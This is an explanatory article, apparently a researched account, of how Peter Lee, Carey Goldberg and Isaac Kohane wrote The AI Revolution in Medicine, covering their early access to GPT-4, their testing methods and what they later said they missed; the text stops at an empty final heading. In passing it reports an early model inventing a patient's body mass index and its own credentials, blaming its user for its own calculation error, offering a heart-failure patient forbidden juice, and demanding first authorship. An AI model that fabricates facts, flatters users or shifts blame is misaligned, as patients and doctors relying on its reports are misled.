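# How Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane wrote The AI Revolution in Medicine

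## How Lee got early access to GPT-4 and recruited his co-authors

In *The AI Revolution in Medicine: GPT-4 and Beyond*, Peter Lee, Carey Goldberg and Isaac Kohane discuss what GPT-4, then a new AI model from OpenAI, might do for doctors, patients and medical researchers. Pearson published the book on 14 April 2023, a month after the model's public release, and the three authors wrote most of it while the model was still secret.

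GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a very large body of text and that answers whatever a user types (the prompt) with text. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, but a small number of people had access to an unfinished version, code-named Davinci3, in 2022. Lee and Kohane were already using this version when OpenAI released ChatGPT, its public chatbot, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT ran on an earlier and weaker model.

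Lee got early access to GPT-4 through a partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, where he was corporate vice president for research and incubations and head of Microsoft Research. He had earlier chaired the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University and led computing projects at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and he had spent about six years working on AI in healthcare. Kohane, known as Zak, chaired the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School. He is a paediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormone disorders, and has a doctorate in computer science. Goldberg, a journalist, was Boston bureau chief of Bloomberg News for most of 2022.

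### Lee's assignment

At a Harvard book talk in the spring of 2023 (the Countway Library published a transcript), Lee said the real instigators were Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said they "pulled me into the tent" at the end of the summer of 2022, using a Microsoft phrase for admitting a colleague to a secret project. Altman similarly wrote in his foreword to *The AI Revolution in Medicine* that he and Scott decided to give a few people early experimental access to learn what GPT-4 would mean in certain key areas, including medicine.

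In *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a 2025 podcast series that went back over the book's predictions, Lee changed his account, recalling that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI presented the model to him and leaving Scott out. He had already described Brockman giving the first demonstration he saw in an interview that Microsoft Research (2023) recorded in the month of GPT-4's release. Most likely Scott and Altman made the decision and Brockman ran the demonstration, perhaps with Altman in the room, which would reconcile the two versions. *First Contact*, the book's opening chapter, also supports the date. Lee wrote there that he had used the model daily for more than six months before its release, which puts the start no later than mid-September 2022.

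For the demonstration, Brockman gave the model questions from the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit. Lee, a computer scientist with no medical training, remembered a score of 5, the maximum, but the explanations struck him more. When Brockman asked the model to account for an answer, its reply used the word "because" and described how one thing in the problem caused another, which caused a third, ruling out certain options. Lee thought of machine learning systems as tools for finding correlations and believed a language model should not be able to produce a causal analysis. He asked Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft colleague in the next seat, where it was coming from, and Horvitz had no idea. Causal language in an answer does not prove that the model reasoned causally, and Lee wrote in the book that the matter was not settled.

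OpenAI and Microsoft asked Lee to find out how Davinci3, and later systems like it, might affect healthcare and transform medical research. Both had a commercial interest in the model. OpenAI was building it, and Microsoft, as Lee recalled in 2025, was about to make a big bet on it. Microsoft had also bought Nuance Communications, a leading maker of medical documentation software, in 2021, a purchase Lee disclosed in the book.

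Lee likes to describe his change of mind about GPT-4 as the "nine stages" of AI grief, although he named only seven of them in 2025. At first he thought that the claims for the model could not be true. When his own researchers were amazed by it, he was annoyed, because he felt they were being duped by the technology. He then became concerned when he saw how much Microsoft meant to stake on something he did not believe in. He was amazed himself only after he tried the model, and he then lost sleep running as many experiments as he could. He was both excited and alarmed. In *First Contact* he described the model's knowledge and eloquence as mixed with "alarmingly absurd blunders", and he gave particular attention to hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact. He told a shorter version at Harvard in 2023 in the same order, from scepticism through annoyance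 to amazement, so at least the outline of his account has stayed the same.

### A doctor who had heard it before

By the autumn of 2022 Lee had concluded that the model was important for medicine and that he was, as he later put it, "in way over my head". Hallucinations do the most harm when the reader cannot tell that they are false, and Lee often couldn't tell on clinical questions. He needed someone who could give the model hard cases and judge its answers.

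Kohane could do that and also follow the computer science. The two had met several times, and Kohane found Lee easy to get along with and comfortable in academic life. But Kohane also had more reason than most doctors to distrust the message. He had earned his doctorate in the 1980s, when expectations for AI were very high, and had then watched the field fall into a slump, known as an "AI winter", after it failed to meet them.

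According to podcast show notes on Peter Attia MD, the site of the physician who hosts the podcast, Lee emailed Kohane in October 2022 and asked him to answer the phone. Lee said that he could not reveal the subject but promised that the call would be worth Kohane's while. Kohane described what followed in a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*. Lee set one condition, that Kohane talk to nobody else about it, and explained that he had needed clearance from the top of the company even to make the call.

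When Lee, Goldberg and Kohane met again for a 2025 episode from Microsoft Research, Lee remembered seeing "polite skepticism" in Kohane's eyes. Kohane said he had been torn. He respected Lee as a sober man who understood the past mistakes of technology companies, including Microsoft, yet Lee was telling him a science fiction story. Kohane had been blunter at Harvard in 2023, when he said that famous professors had once told him how they were going to change everything, and that he had first wondered what game Lee was playing.

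Kohane was excited when Lee showed him what Davinci3 could do, but like Lee, he was more impressed once he used the model himself. After Lee gave him direct access, he tried it on difficult cases, including a newborn with ambiguous genitalia, a problem from his own specialty, and was "dumbfounded".

In 2023 Kohane said he had expected a system like GPT-4 to arrive perhaps five years later than it did, but in 2025 he described it as something "we thought was 30 years away". He may have meant his own forecast the first time and his profession's the second, but his surprise may also have grown with retelling, which is a reason to prefer the earlier accounts where they differ from the later ones.

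Kohane joined partly out of amazement and partly because his conversations with Lee convinced him that they both wanted a large but safe effect on health. Using the model also revived an old worry about how much doctors vary. Even within Harvard-affiliated hospitals, he said, a patient could see one physician who understood the case and the plan, and then others who did not. He thought a tool like this could bring weaker or more harried doctors closer to the level of the better ones. This medical hope was separate from Microsoft's commercial one, but it also gave him a reason to want the tool to work.

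### Why they wanted a journalist

Lee said in 2023 that he wanted a book because the medical community should take charge of deciding whether, when and how to use such technology, and doctors needed help to get up to speed quickly. Kohane supplied the medical expertise, but Lee said Microsoft's public relations staff hated the idea of bringing him in because it joined two elite institutions, Microsoft and Harvard.

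Lee also worried that readers would take the book for a sales pitch for Microsoft technology. That suspicion would be understandable, since he worked for Microsoft and the company had plans for the model. A journalist with no post at Microsoft, OpenAI or Harvard might make the book more credible.

She would also help with the prose. Neither Lee nor Kohane felt confident writing for the public. Kohane was sure that they had plenty of material but that, on their own, they would fail to get it across to the people they most wanted to reach. Lee said the danger was a "hopelessly academic style" that nobody could read.

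In the 2025 conversation, the authors mentioned only style as a reason for choosing a journalist. Lee had given both reasons in 2023, a few weeks after publication, when the book still faced suspicion that it was corporate marketing. The second reason was probably dropped because anecdotes get shorter with retelling, but anyone who knows only the later version will miss that the authors chose a journalist partly to address a conflict of interest they had recognized.

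Kohane proposed Goldberg. They had known each other for about 25 years and had worked together before, and she had always gone to him when she wanted scientific hype debunked. When people were saying that the Human Genome Project would change everything, he told her to expect ten years of bad news first. So when he called her at seven one morning, "just beside himself" after trying Davinci3, she took his excitement as evidence that this was more than hype. She was also, she said, "ripe for the plucking", having just quit her job at Bloomberg.

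Goldberg joined without the trial period that had changed Lee's and Kohane's minds. They had access to Davinci3 before she did, and she remembered mostly wanting them to let her use it, despite its inaccuracies, so she could ask it her own medical questions. Lee said she never went through any stages of grief and embraced the project from the beginning.

Goldberg could lend the book some credibility, because she had covered health and science for most of the time since 2002 and owed nothing to either company. But Kohane, who picked her, was an old source of hers and one of the two writers whose claims she would have to question, and his word was her first reason to believe in the model. The whole recruitment relied on personal trust. Kohane listened to Lee because Lee was sober-minded, and Goldberg listened to Kohane because he was a sceptic. Those were sensible reasons to look at the model,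 but they also produced a team in which nobody was unconvinced, since the two scientists had already given up their disbelief and Goldberg had not started with any.

### When the book began

Lee has given two accounts of the order of events. In the 2023 version, he saw the model's importance by the autumn, brought in Kohane, decided with him to write a book, and then invited Goldberg. "And so we started writing and then Chat-GPT happened", he said, and the sudden urgency more or less ruined their December holidays.

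The 2025 version starts with ChatGPT. Three or four days after its release, in early December 2022, Lee got an email from a colleague who ran a clinic. The clinic's receptionist was now using ChatGPT to write after-visit notes to patients, and the colleague thought this was great. The email set off a huge internal discussion. Lee and Kohane knew enough about hallucinations to feel that they should write something on what the technology could and could not do. Lee then said, "I can't remember the timing", but recalled that the two of them decided to write a book and that Kohane then thought of Goldberg.

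The two versions are only a few weeks apart, but they differ on why the book was started. In one, people who knew about a technology that was still secret set out to prepare the medical profession for it. In the other, they were reacting to a clinic that was already sending patients text from an unreliable tool.

One piece of evidence comes from outside the team, an undated online profile of Goldberg, The Trebuchet's *Carey Goldberg*. According to the profile, she left Bloomberg in late 2022 to concentrate on science and medical stories, and "has also been co-authoring a book" on ChatGPT-type AI and medicine. The wording suggests that the book was still unfinished at the time, and the date of her departure fits her memory of having just left her job when Kohane phoned. But the profile cannot establish which version of the beginning is right, because "late 2022" covers both sides of 30 November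 and the profile gives no date for the start of the book. The mention of ChatGPT doesn't help either, since the public knew that name and nobody could have put GPT-4 in a public profile while the model remained secret. The profile's writer also calls Goldberg a friend, so the information may well have come from her.

The smaller clues suggest the earlier start. Kohane dates Lee's email to him to October. Lee recalled asking Davinci3 in October and November whether the first research paper on it should be a single page, like Watson and Crick's on DNA, so he was considering some kind of publication before ChatGPT appeared, though not necessarily a book. Goldberg, describing the period of the seven o'clock call, recalled knowing that there would be snags "when generative AI hit the world", which sounds like a memory from before ChatGPT. On the other side, Kohane said in 2023 that he formed his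 own aim for the book after ChatGPT's release. He saw that patients were going to use these systems whatever the medical establishment did, and decided to write mainly for doctors so that they could lead in deploying the systems safely.

Lee's 2023 version deserves more weight because he gave it within about half a year of the events, with both co-authors beside him, and neither corrected him. When he gave his 2025 version, he added a warning about the exact point in dispute. The clinic's email may still have turned a loose plan into a definite book, or a slow draft into a rushed one, but that is a guess, and only a dated contract or an early draft could confirm it. Either way, the authors committed themselves early. When the writing started, Kohane had known of the model for at most two months if the 2023 version is right, and Lee had been using it for about three months if the 2025 version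 is right.

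## How the authors tested an unreleased model, and what they missed

Lee and Kohane learned about the model mainly by chatting with it. In the book's opening chapter, Lee reported thousands of sessions with Davinci3, enough that his judgment did not depend on a lucky or unlucky first impression. Both men had deep training in computer science, but according to the Countway Library transcript, Goldberg told the Harvard audience that much of the book was "them throwing stuff at GPT-4 and seeing what it does".

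### Rules for printing a conversation

Lee and colleagues adopted several rules about what they printed, and the most important was to use mostly GPT-4's first response to a prompt. GPT-4 words its answer differently each time it gets the same prompt, and sometimes it gives a different answer altogether. OpenAI's interface had a button for generating another response, and Lee admitted it was tempting to try several times and keep the best one. He compared this to giving a job candidate several chances at the same interview question.

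They printed prompts exactly as typed, including spelling mistakes, so that they could not reword a question afterwards to suit the answer. They often shortened the model's responses but never otherwise changed them. They set Davinci3's output in a separate typeface so that readers would not attribute to the released GPT-4 something only the unfinished version had done.

These rules guard against picking the best answer within a conversation, but not against picking the best conversation out of thousands. Shortening also lets the authors decide which parts of an answer readers see. And the rules don't account for how the user frames the question, which can change even the first response. Kohane found this in a later experiment that he described to Lee in 2025. He gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low but not absent growth hormone. It recommended hormone treatment when he told it that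 it was a paediatric endocrinologist, but recommended against treatment in a separate session when he told it that it worked for the insurance company. Kohane thought its reasons against treatment were better.

### What the authors could not measure

The closest they came to a formal medical test was the US Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly in their own testing. Earlier researchers had found that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark. Lee didn't say how many questions they used or where the questions came from, so an outsider could not repeat the test exactly. Exam questions are also easier than medical practice in that they supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers.

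The authors could not rule out that the model had been trained on the questions, because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. At Harvard, Kohane also worried that the model might have learned medical practices that differ from Boston's if, for example, much of the medical text came from Southeast Asia.

They also had no control group. Business Insider India's *The newest version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam* (2023) quoted Kohane writing in the book that the model was "better than many doctors I've observed". But he was comparing it with doctors he remembered, not doctors working through the same cases.

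Kohane later ran a more systematic test. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, he selected 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients and decided which patient in each pair to prioritise, defer or send to the emergency room. He then put the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The models did well on straightforward cases but agreed with him much less on ambiguous ones, especially when both patients had acute needs. He was still the only judge, but using a fixed set of cases let him count the disagreements and see which kinds of cases produced them.

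Few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft could repeat the book's conversations before March 2023. After that anyone could try GPT-4, but the model had changed since the authors tested it as Davinci3.

### The invented body mass index

To see whether Davinci3 could write a medical note, Lee gave it a transcript from a public dataset of medical conversations. In the transcript, a doctor sees Meg, a 20-year-old runner with signs of an eating disorder, and weighs her without saying the result aloud. Davinci3 wrote that she was severely underweight, with a body mass index of 14.8. Body mass index is calculated from weight and height, but the transcript gave only her height, 5 feet 5 inches. Lee and colleagues worked out that 14.8 would mean a weight of about 89 pounds, which is plausible for such a patient, so a busy doctor could easily miss that the figure was made up.

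Lee then opened a separate session, because GPT-4 seemed to have trouble recognizing its mistakes in the session where it had made them. He supplied the transcript and the note and asked for any facts in the note that did not appear explicitly in the transcript. GPT-4 flagged the body mass index but treated it as a real number that the doctor had kept from the patient. It recommended adding that the number came from the clinician's measurement or estimate, which would have wrongly attributed a false number to the clinician.

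The second session missed other errors. Davinci3 had written that Meg denied feeling suicidal, but when the doctor asks her directly in the transcript, she replies only that she is busy and not concerned about happiness. Davinci3 had also recorded a discussion of hospitalization with Meg and her mother, although the transcript ends before the mother comes in.

GPT-4's newer note on the same visit also described Meg as "not suicidal", and Lee told readers that this note "looks fine, and indeed it is". The second session had missed the invented denial in the earlier note, and Lee missed it in this one. The denial could matter more to Meg's safety than her exact weight.

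*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT 4* (2023), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that Lee co-wrote, gave doctors the same advice about using a new session and said GPT-4 could be "very good at catching such mistakes". Meg's case supports a weaker claim, that a new session catches some mistakes and misses or misreads others. Lee also insisted that a human review every output, but his own review shows how hard that is when the text reads well.

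Lee left other errors uncorrected too. When he asked for statistics on paperwork, GPT-4 attributed a finding about nurses to a 2019 study in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Lee's footnote for the finding instead cites an article in *Applied Clinical Informatics*, so GPT-4 may have invented the reference. When GPT-4 explained an insurance notice, it told the patient that he owed $24.39 and that this included $33.38 in adjustments.

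Lee also tried examples from research papers meant to expose the limits of language models, and reported that GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. One problem was how to get a sofa onto the roof of a house. GPT-4 suggested running a rope through a single pulley fixed to the chimney or a beam to reduce the force needed. But a single fixed pulley only changes the direction of the pull, so the helpers still have to lift the sofa's full weight. Lee praised the instructions as common sense. He was looking for signs of understanding, and a fluent answer can give that impression even when a detail is wrong.

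### A wrong correlation

Kohane gave GPT-4 ten days of figures for a patient's salt intake and blood pressure. GPT-4 correctly said that the figures could not show whether the salt had caused the rise in blood pressure. He then asked how strongly the two were correlated, and GPT-4 reported a Pearson coefficient of 0.88, whereas Kohane had calculated 0.97. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

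When he asked about the difference, GPT-4 first suggested that he had entered the data or done the calculation incorrectly, then that he might have used another formula, such as Spearman's, or rounded differently. Rounding could not explain so large a gap. Spearman's formula could not explain it either, because it compares only the order of the values. Salt intake and blood pressure both rose every day, so it would give exactly 1.

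Kohane pasted in his code and its result. GPT-4 then agreed that the answer was 0.97 and said it had forgotten to square one of the terms. Lee and colleagues suspected that it had made up this explanation too. Lee advised readers to be especially alert when GPT-4 tells them that they have made a mistake. Kohane could settle the argument because a statistics program had given him the exact answer, but doctors who disagree with the model about a diagnosis will often have no such decisive evidence.

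### Why Davinci3 scolded Lee

In the autumn of 2022, Lee asked Davinci3 to summarize an article in which Kohane described managing his 90-year-old mother's heart failure with an internet-connected scale and a simple algorithm. Lee was struggling to care for his elderly father and wondered whether the model could stand in for him and keep his father company. As an experiment, he proposed that it play Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's mother.

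Davinci3 called this "a very risky and ethically questionable idea". It asked what would happen if she found out, and offered instead to help mother and son call each other. When Lee insisted, it played Kohane while Lee played the mother. Afterwards it told Lee that the two of them "deserve better than that". Lee wrote that the scolding led him to spend more time with his father.

The role-play itself is less impressive. Davinci3 played a doctor whose mother has heart failure. When the mother asked for orange juice and mentioned that her doctors did not want her to drink it, Davinci3 offered to pick some up. Lee did not remark on this. The offer may be a small case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, yet Lee later cited the same conversation as evidence that the early model was not sycophantic.

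### Kohane's patients

Kohane tested the model on harder medical problems, including the newborn with ambiguous genitalia. According to the show notes on Peter Attia MD, the baby had a small phallus with a hole at its base, and the doctors could not feel any testicles. Kohane gave the model these findings along with ultrasound and hormone results. It worked through the case and correctly diagnosed congenital adrenal hyperplasia, in which the adrenal glands produce too much male hormone before birth. In a passage quoted by Business Insider India, Kohane wrote that it did this "just as I would, with all my years of study and experience". He was also anxious, because millions of families would soon have access to such advice and he could not see how anyone could certify it as safe.

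Harvard Medical School's *Machine healing* probably overstates the difficulty of the case when it says it might have stymied even an experienced endocrinologist. Congenital adrenal hyperplasia is rare among babies in general, but it is the most common cause of ambiguous genitalia, so a specialist would consider it early. The model showed that it could apply specialist knowledge in a sensible order, which would help a doctor outside the field, but the case did not require it to find something that specialists overlook.

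Another of Kohane's cases is a better test of that. He told the Harvard audience about a patient with an unusual form of a genetic disease and ten mutated genes. The model picked the gene that laboratory work had already identified as responsible. Kohane's group had not published the result, so the model could not simply have read it. But this was a single case, and a random guess would have had a one in ten chance of being right.

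In the 2025 series finale, Kohane told Lee about Atul Butte, his former graduate student and a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who had recently died. While the authors were writing the book, Butte learned that he had a rare tumour, and his wife sent Kohane the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations. Kohane entered both into GPT-4 and asked for the right treatment. By his account, the reply was a question about whether he was sure of the diagnosis, because the mutations were not characteristic of that tumour. Butte's doctors had misdiagnosed him, and they changed the diagnosis and the therapy.

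This case is the most striking because the model questioned something Kohane had taken for granted. However, he was paraphrasing its reply from memory more than two years later. A single success also cannot show how often the model would question a correct diagnosis, which could delay treatment.

### The model became politer

OpenAI was still aligning Davinci3, or training it to behave as the company wanted, and the model's manner changed while the authors were writing. At Harvard, Lee recalled that the early version was more willing to disagree with users and accuse them of being wrong, even when it was clearly wrong itself. When he discussed the first research paper on the model with it, it asked to be a co-author, then said it should be first author. After its release, it answered the question about authorship very politely.

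The authors missed the old version of the model. In the Countway Library talk, Goldberg said it had been "kind of lobotomized", or rather had undergone something like that, and Kohane said it had once felt like "a real intellectual colleague". He and Davinci3 had argued over one point in the newborn case until it produced a rare reason it might be right, and both then agreed that his explanation was more probable.

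But the new version also made fewer things up. When Lee asked Davinci3 how it knew so much about the diabetes drug metformin, it claimed to have a master's degree in public health. When he challenged this, it said it was "just messing around". The released GPT-4 answered that it had learned from its training data. It also left the body mass index out of Meg's note. Lee thought the politer model was safer for medicine, although it could still blame its user, as it did in the correlation exchange.

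Lee said the change was a big problem for the book, because the authors had already written it. They kept some of the old conversations and added GPT-4's responses to the same or similar prompts. This gives readers comparisons that nobody could produce today, though usually with only one response from each version. The drawback is that some of the most vivid scenes, including the scolding that opens the first chapter, come from a version the public never had. When Lee repeated the impersonation request, GPT-4 responded that it could certainly take on the role, adding only a reminder that it was not really Kohane.

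### What they missed

By 2025 the authors had listed things they had missed, several of them because of how they had worked. Lee said they missed sycophancy after testing a model that "would tell you you're an idiot". He now thinks sycophancy is related to making models follow instructions, which Davinci3 did badly. When he asked it to rewrite a poem with internal rhyme in every line, the last line had none, and its replies acknowledged this only after he pointed it out. Sycophancy had become a practical problem by the time of the podcast, when OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because the model agreed with users too much.

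Goldberg said they "totally missed" models that take in images and other data besides text. Almost all the conversations they printed were in text. Lee had also not thought of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the relevant parts of a patient's record and adds them to the prompt so the model can base its answer on them. When he first encountered the technique, he expected it to solve hallucination, but that turned out to be much harder. Kohane pointed out that the software choosing the passages does not reason as deeply as the model that reads them, so it can leave out something important. He thought models that can read a whole record at once might make the technique unnecessary.

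They had also written about a single doctor, nurse or patient using the model, and Lee said he never stepped back to think about the whole health system. Kohane gave the example of a patient who has an expensive heart transplant, goes home without blood thinners and has a stroke. Helping one doctor work better does not prevent this if nobody coordinates the care. Kohane did defend the book against Lee on one point, since it ends with an AI that coordinates services for a woman throughout her life.

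Goldberg said of regulation, "We punted," adding that they had left the question to the AI itself. Lee had considered licensing models as if they were doctors but rejected the idea while writing, and he was still sceptical in 2025. He argued that a licensing exam rests on the assumption that the candidate is a human being with common sense who cares about life. Kohane was less apologetic about the gap, because the authors had warned that premature regulation might focus on the wrong thing. Lee also thought they had underplayed bias, while Kohane argued that bias is easier to measure and correct in a model than in 100,000 doctors.

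### What they got right

The authors' clearest success was predicting that AI would take over paperwork, especially the notes doctors write after seeing a patient. Kohane said he had not seen any technology spread faster in medicine than software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Lee admitted the prediction was not very risky, because many clinics already paid human scribes. But he had doubted that hospitals would pay for the software, and they did.

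Doctors have adopted these tools, but it is less clear that the tools save time, which was much of their appeal in the book. Kohane told Lee that trials had "in fact shown no gain in time". He guessed that doctors in a trial check the notes more carefully because they know someone is watching. Goldberg disagreed with the finding, citing doctors who no longer had to finish their notes at home. Her examples justify more study, but they are weaker evidence than trials. In another controlled study, by Christopher Longhurst of the University of California, San Diego, AI-drafted replies to patients were friendlier and more detailed, but doctors who reviewed them properly did not clearly save time.

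The authors also predicted that doctors and AI would do better together than either would alone. Sébastien Bubeck, a contributor to the book who had since moved to OpenAI, told Lee about a study in which ChatGPT did better alone than doctors did with its help. Doctors working alone were right about 75 percent of the time, doctors using ChatGPT 80 percent, and ChatGPT alone about 90 percent. Kohane thought this was because typing the right context into a chatbot takes effort and interrupts a doctor's thinking. If he is right, better software might close the gap. Goldberg wanted to know more about the study's conditions, and Lee stressed that it was just one test.

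## What Carey Goldberg did as the journalist co-author

Goldberg turned the work of two academics into a book the public would read, and she spoke for patients.

Goldberg started out as a foreign correspondent. According to The Trebuchet, she reported from Moscow for the Associated Press and the *Los Angeles Times* as the Soviet Union broke up, and later became Boston bureau chief of *The New York Times*. After a year on a science journalism fellowship at MIT, she covered health for *The Boston Globe* and the radio station WBUR, where she hosted a section called CommonHealth. Bloomberg made her its Boston bureau chief in March 2021. Her new editors highlighted her background in healthcare and biotech in the hiring announcement, which Roush reprinted in *Bloomberg hires Goldberg as Boston bureau chief*. She had also written a memoir with two friends, so she had already worked on a book with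 three authors.

Goldberg was more independent of Microsoft than of Kohane's ideas. She attended his precision medicine conference every autumn, according to the moderator at Harvard. In 2025 she joked that she had been "drinking Zak's Kool-Aid for a very long time", meaning he had long ago persuaded her that medicine fails to learn what it could from patients' records.

### The editing

Goldberg told the Harvard audience that her role was basically to "deprogram" Lee and Kohane from their academic writing habits. Early on she urged them to "dare to be sexy", and Kohane remembered her saying "enough throat clearing", by which she meant the preamble academics like to put before their point. She cut whole paragraphs and pages, and said they tolerated it well. Lee recalled in the 2025 conversation from Microsoft Research that she went through every page and wanted something on each one to make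 the reader turn to the next. He said this had affected his writing ever since. Kohane now asks GPT-4 to write in the style of Carey Goldberg.

Goldberg's hardest editing problem was probably Lee's preoccupation with whether GPT-4 understands what it reads and writes. It maddened him that GPT-4 seemed to reason in ways he had thought impossible for a language model. According to the Countway Library transcript, Goldberg let him spend one chapter on the question. In that chapter, chapter 3, he concluded that the latest scientific tests fail to prove that GPT-4 lacks understanding. Lee credited her with drawing out enough emotion for him to express his frustration, and he writes in the chapter that GPT-4's answers left him "quite frustrated" and no closer to settling the question. Academics usually leave such feelings out, but Lee's are useful because they show readers that an expert with months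 of access was stuck.

Lee did not keep to the one-chapter limit, and admitted that he turned chapter 6 into a continuation of chapter 3. Lee and colleagues list "Is GPT-4 simply a glorified auto-completion engine?" among chapter 6's headings. Lee called chapter 3 probably the longest in the book, but at 32 pages it is slightly shorter than the chapters on paperwork and science. Chapters 3 and 6 together take up 60 pages, about a fifth of the book, though chapter 6 also covers mathematics and coding.

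Goldberg answered that "from the patient point of view, we don't care", because the model does what it does. Lee ends chapter 3 close to her position, by asking whether the answer matters for medicine. The position has some merit, since doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work. But they can do so because trials have shown how often those drugs help and harm patients. Nobody had run such trials on GPT-4, so patients had neither an explanation of how it worked nor good evidence of when it would fail.

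### Who wrote what

Lee signed chapter 1, and at Harvard he spoke of chapters 3 and 6 as his own. The moderator there also credited him with the chapter on paperwork. In his 2025 Microsoft Research podcast series, Lee said that Kohane wrote chapter 4, "Trust but Verify" (*What AI's impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry*), and that Goldberg wrote chapter 5, "The AI-Augmented Patient" (*Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*). He also told Kohane that he remembered the opening Kohane wrote for chapter 8, on science, about Kohane's first patient dying in his arms.

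It is less clear who wrote Chapter 9, on safety. Lee read from it in Microsoft Research's *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health* without naming an author, perhaps because the co-authors wrote it together.

The prologue is an unsigned short story. Lee told Goldberg in 2025 that she had written it and that he thought Kohane had worked on it with her. She called it a "little vignette that we made up". In the story, Kristen Chan, a hospital resident, is treating a young man whose blood pressure is collapsing. She asks GPT-4 on her phone what to do. It links his falling white blood cell count to an experimental antibiotic and suggests a treatment. Later it writes the request to his insurer for a different drug. The hospital's administrators do not condone using GPT-4, but Kristen and her colleagues use it every day and double-check its answers.

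Lee and colleagues told readers that the story was fiction but overstated the case by saying that everything in it was "well within documented current capabilities" of GPT-4. In the story, Kristen's GPT-4 draws on the patient's last three blood tests and a recently published paper. In chapter 1, the released model's stated knowledge cutoff is September 2021. Kristen would need other software to connect GPT-4 to hospital records and current research, and the story leaves this out.

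The story also contains a medical mistake. Kristen's next patient has myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but when a nurse asks for the research on a possible trial, GPT-4 gives results from patients with "genetically similar melanoma", which is a skin cancer. The authors invented the dialogue, so the mistake is presumably theirs. All three missed it, and it appeared in the sample that Pearson gave to reviewers. It is the kind of fluent error that they warn doctors to look for.

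Doctors did behave as the prologue predicted. Sara Murray, chief health AI officer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Lee that she gives ChatGPT complex cases on her rounds and asks what else she should consider. Goldberg felt validated by this but was also troubled that doctors were still doing it without their hospitals' support.

### Speaking for patients

Goldberg felt able to represent patients because she had no medical degree or doctorate and had taken their side for years as a reporter. Before she had access to Davinci3, she was also, like the public, impatient to try a tool that experts warned about but kept using themselves.

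She was more careful in chapter 5. In a passage that Lee read aloud, she wrote that keeping a human in the loop looked like the solution to GPT-4's errors for now, but that "it matters which humans are in the loop". She had seen from years of patients searching their symptoms online, and from the misinformation of the pandemic, how badly people could go wrong on their own. She had no doubt they would use GPT-4 for medical questions anyway, and often. In Lee's summary, the authors hoped AI might be a lifeline for patients without adequate care, or a third member of the team alongside doctor and patient.

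At Harvard, Goldberg offered two pieces of evidence that patients would benefit. One was a story she had heard the day before from a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital. A nurse had suffered severe hand pain for about eight weeks and had seen an orthopaedic specialist and a rheumatologist. She put her own clinical data into a chatbot, which listed medicines among the possible causes. She stopped taking one of them, and the pain went away. The story is encouraging, but Goldberg heard it second-hand, the patient had professional training, and stopping a prescribed drug can be dangerous.

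Her other evidence was a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* the week before. John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that verified doctors had answered on a Reddit forum and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Health professionals then rated both sets of answers without being told which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's in about 79 percent of evaluations, and rated 45 percent of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with just under 5 percent of the doctors'. Goldberg drew on these ratings when she said the chatbot's answers were ten times more likely to be considered empathetic.

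She suggested one explanation, that a chatbot can write five paragraphs in ten seconds. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52. The doctors were also volunteers replying to strangers on the internet, so their answers are a poor guide to how they talk to their own patients. The raters were not the people who had asked the questions, and they did not check the answers for accuracy. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT can write a kinder message than a hurried doctor, but not that patients who follow its advice do better.

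Kohane had a related objection, which he said he had already raised with Lee in the book. He said some of the most popular doctors are popular because they are empathetic, and are not necessarily the best doctors. Goldberg replied that much of healthcare is persuading patients to do what is good for them, so it was worth testing whether even a flattering model might get results.

By 2025, there was more evidence that patients used AI than that it helped them. In the series finale from Microsoft Research, Goldberg cited an interview in which a reporter asked Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, about the company's Copilot and Bing receiving 50 million medical queries a day. That figure does not measure how good the answers were. Kohane said people with a health problem now used AI routinely, often because they could not get a doctor. Even residents at Massachusetts General could not find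 a primary care doctor. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, still named reading medical images as AI's most significant contribution, because randomized trials had validated it, and treated greater autonomy for patients as a future opportunity.

The patient advocate Dave deBronkart, known as e-Patient Dave, wrote in *The AI Revolution, Revisited* (2025) that Lee, Goldberg and Kohane had correctly anticipated the "human and institutional realities" of generative AI. DeBronkart survived advanced kidney cancer after learning from other patients online how to cope with the side effects of his drug, and he checked their advice with his doctors before acting on it. But he was also a guest on Lee's podcast, and Goldberg pointed out that he was too brilliant to be a typical patient.

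She was more disappointed than he was. She had hoped for a product that patients could give their whole medical record and then question as they would a specialist. She thought AI was probably making healthcare less equal, since better-off and better-connected people were most likely to use it. It also bothered her that nobody was systematically collecting patients' experiences, good or bad. When Kohane suggested that she write a book about them, she wondered what institution would gather the stories.

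The articles that Microsoft Research lists under her name show the same interest in patients. In April 2023 she published an opinion piece called *This time, the hype about AI in medicine is warranted*. Her journal pieces in 2024 included *When Patients Take AI into Their Own Hands* in April and *Managing Patient Use of Generative Health AI* in December. The titles suggest that she no longer felt she had to persuade readers the technology was important and had turned to how patients should use it.

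### Risk, rules and consent

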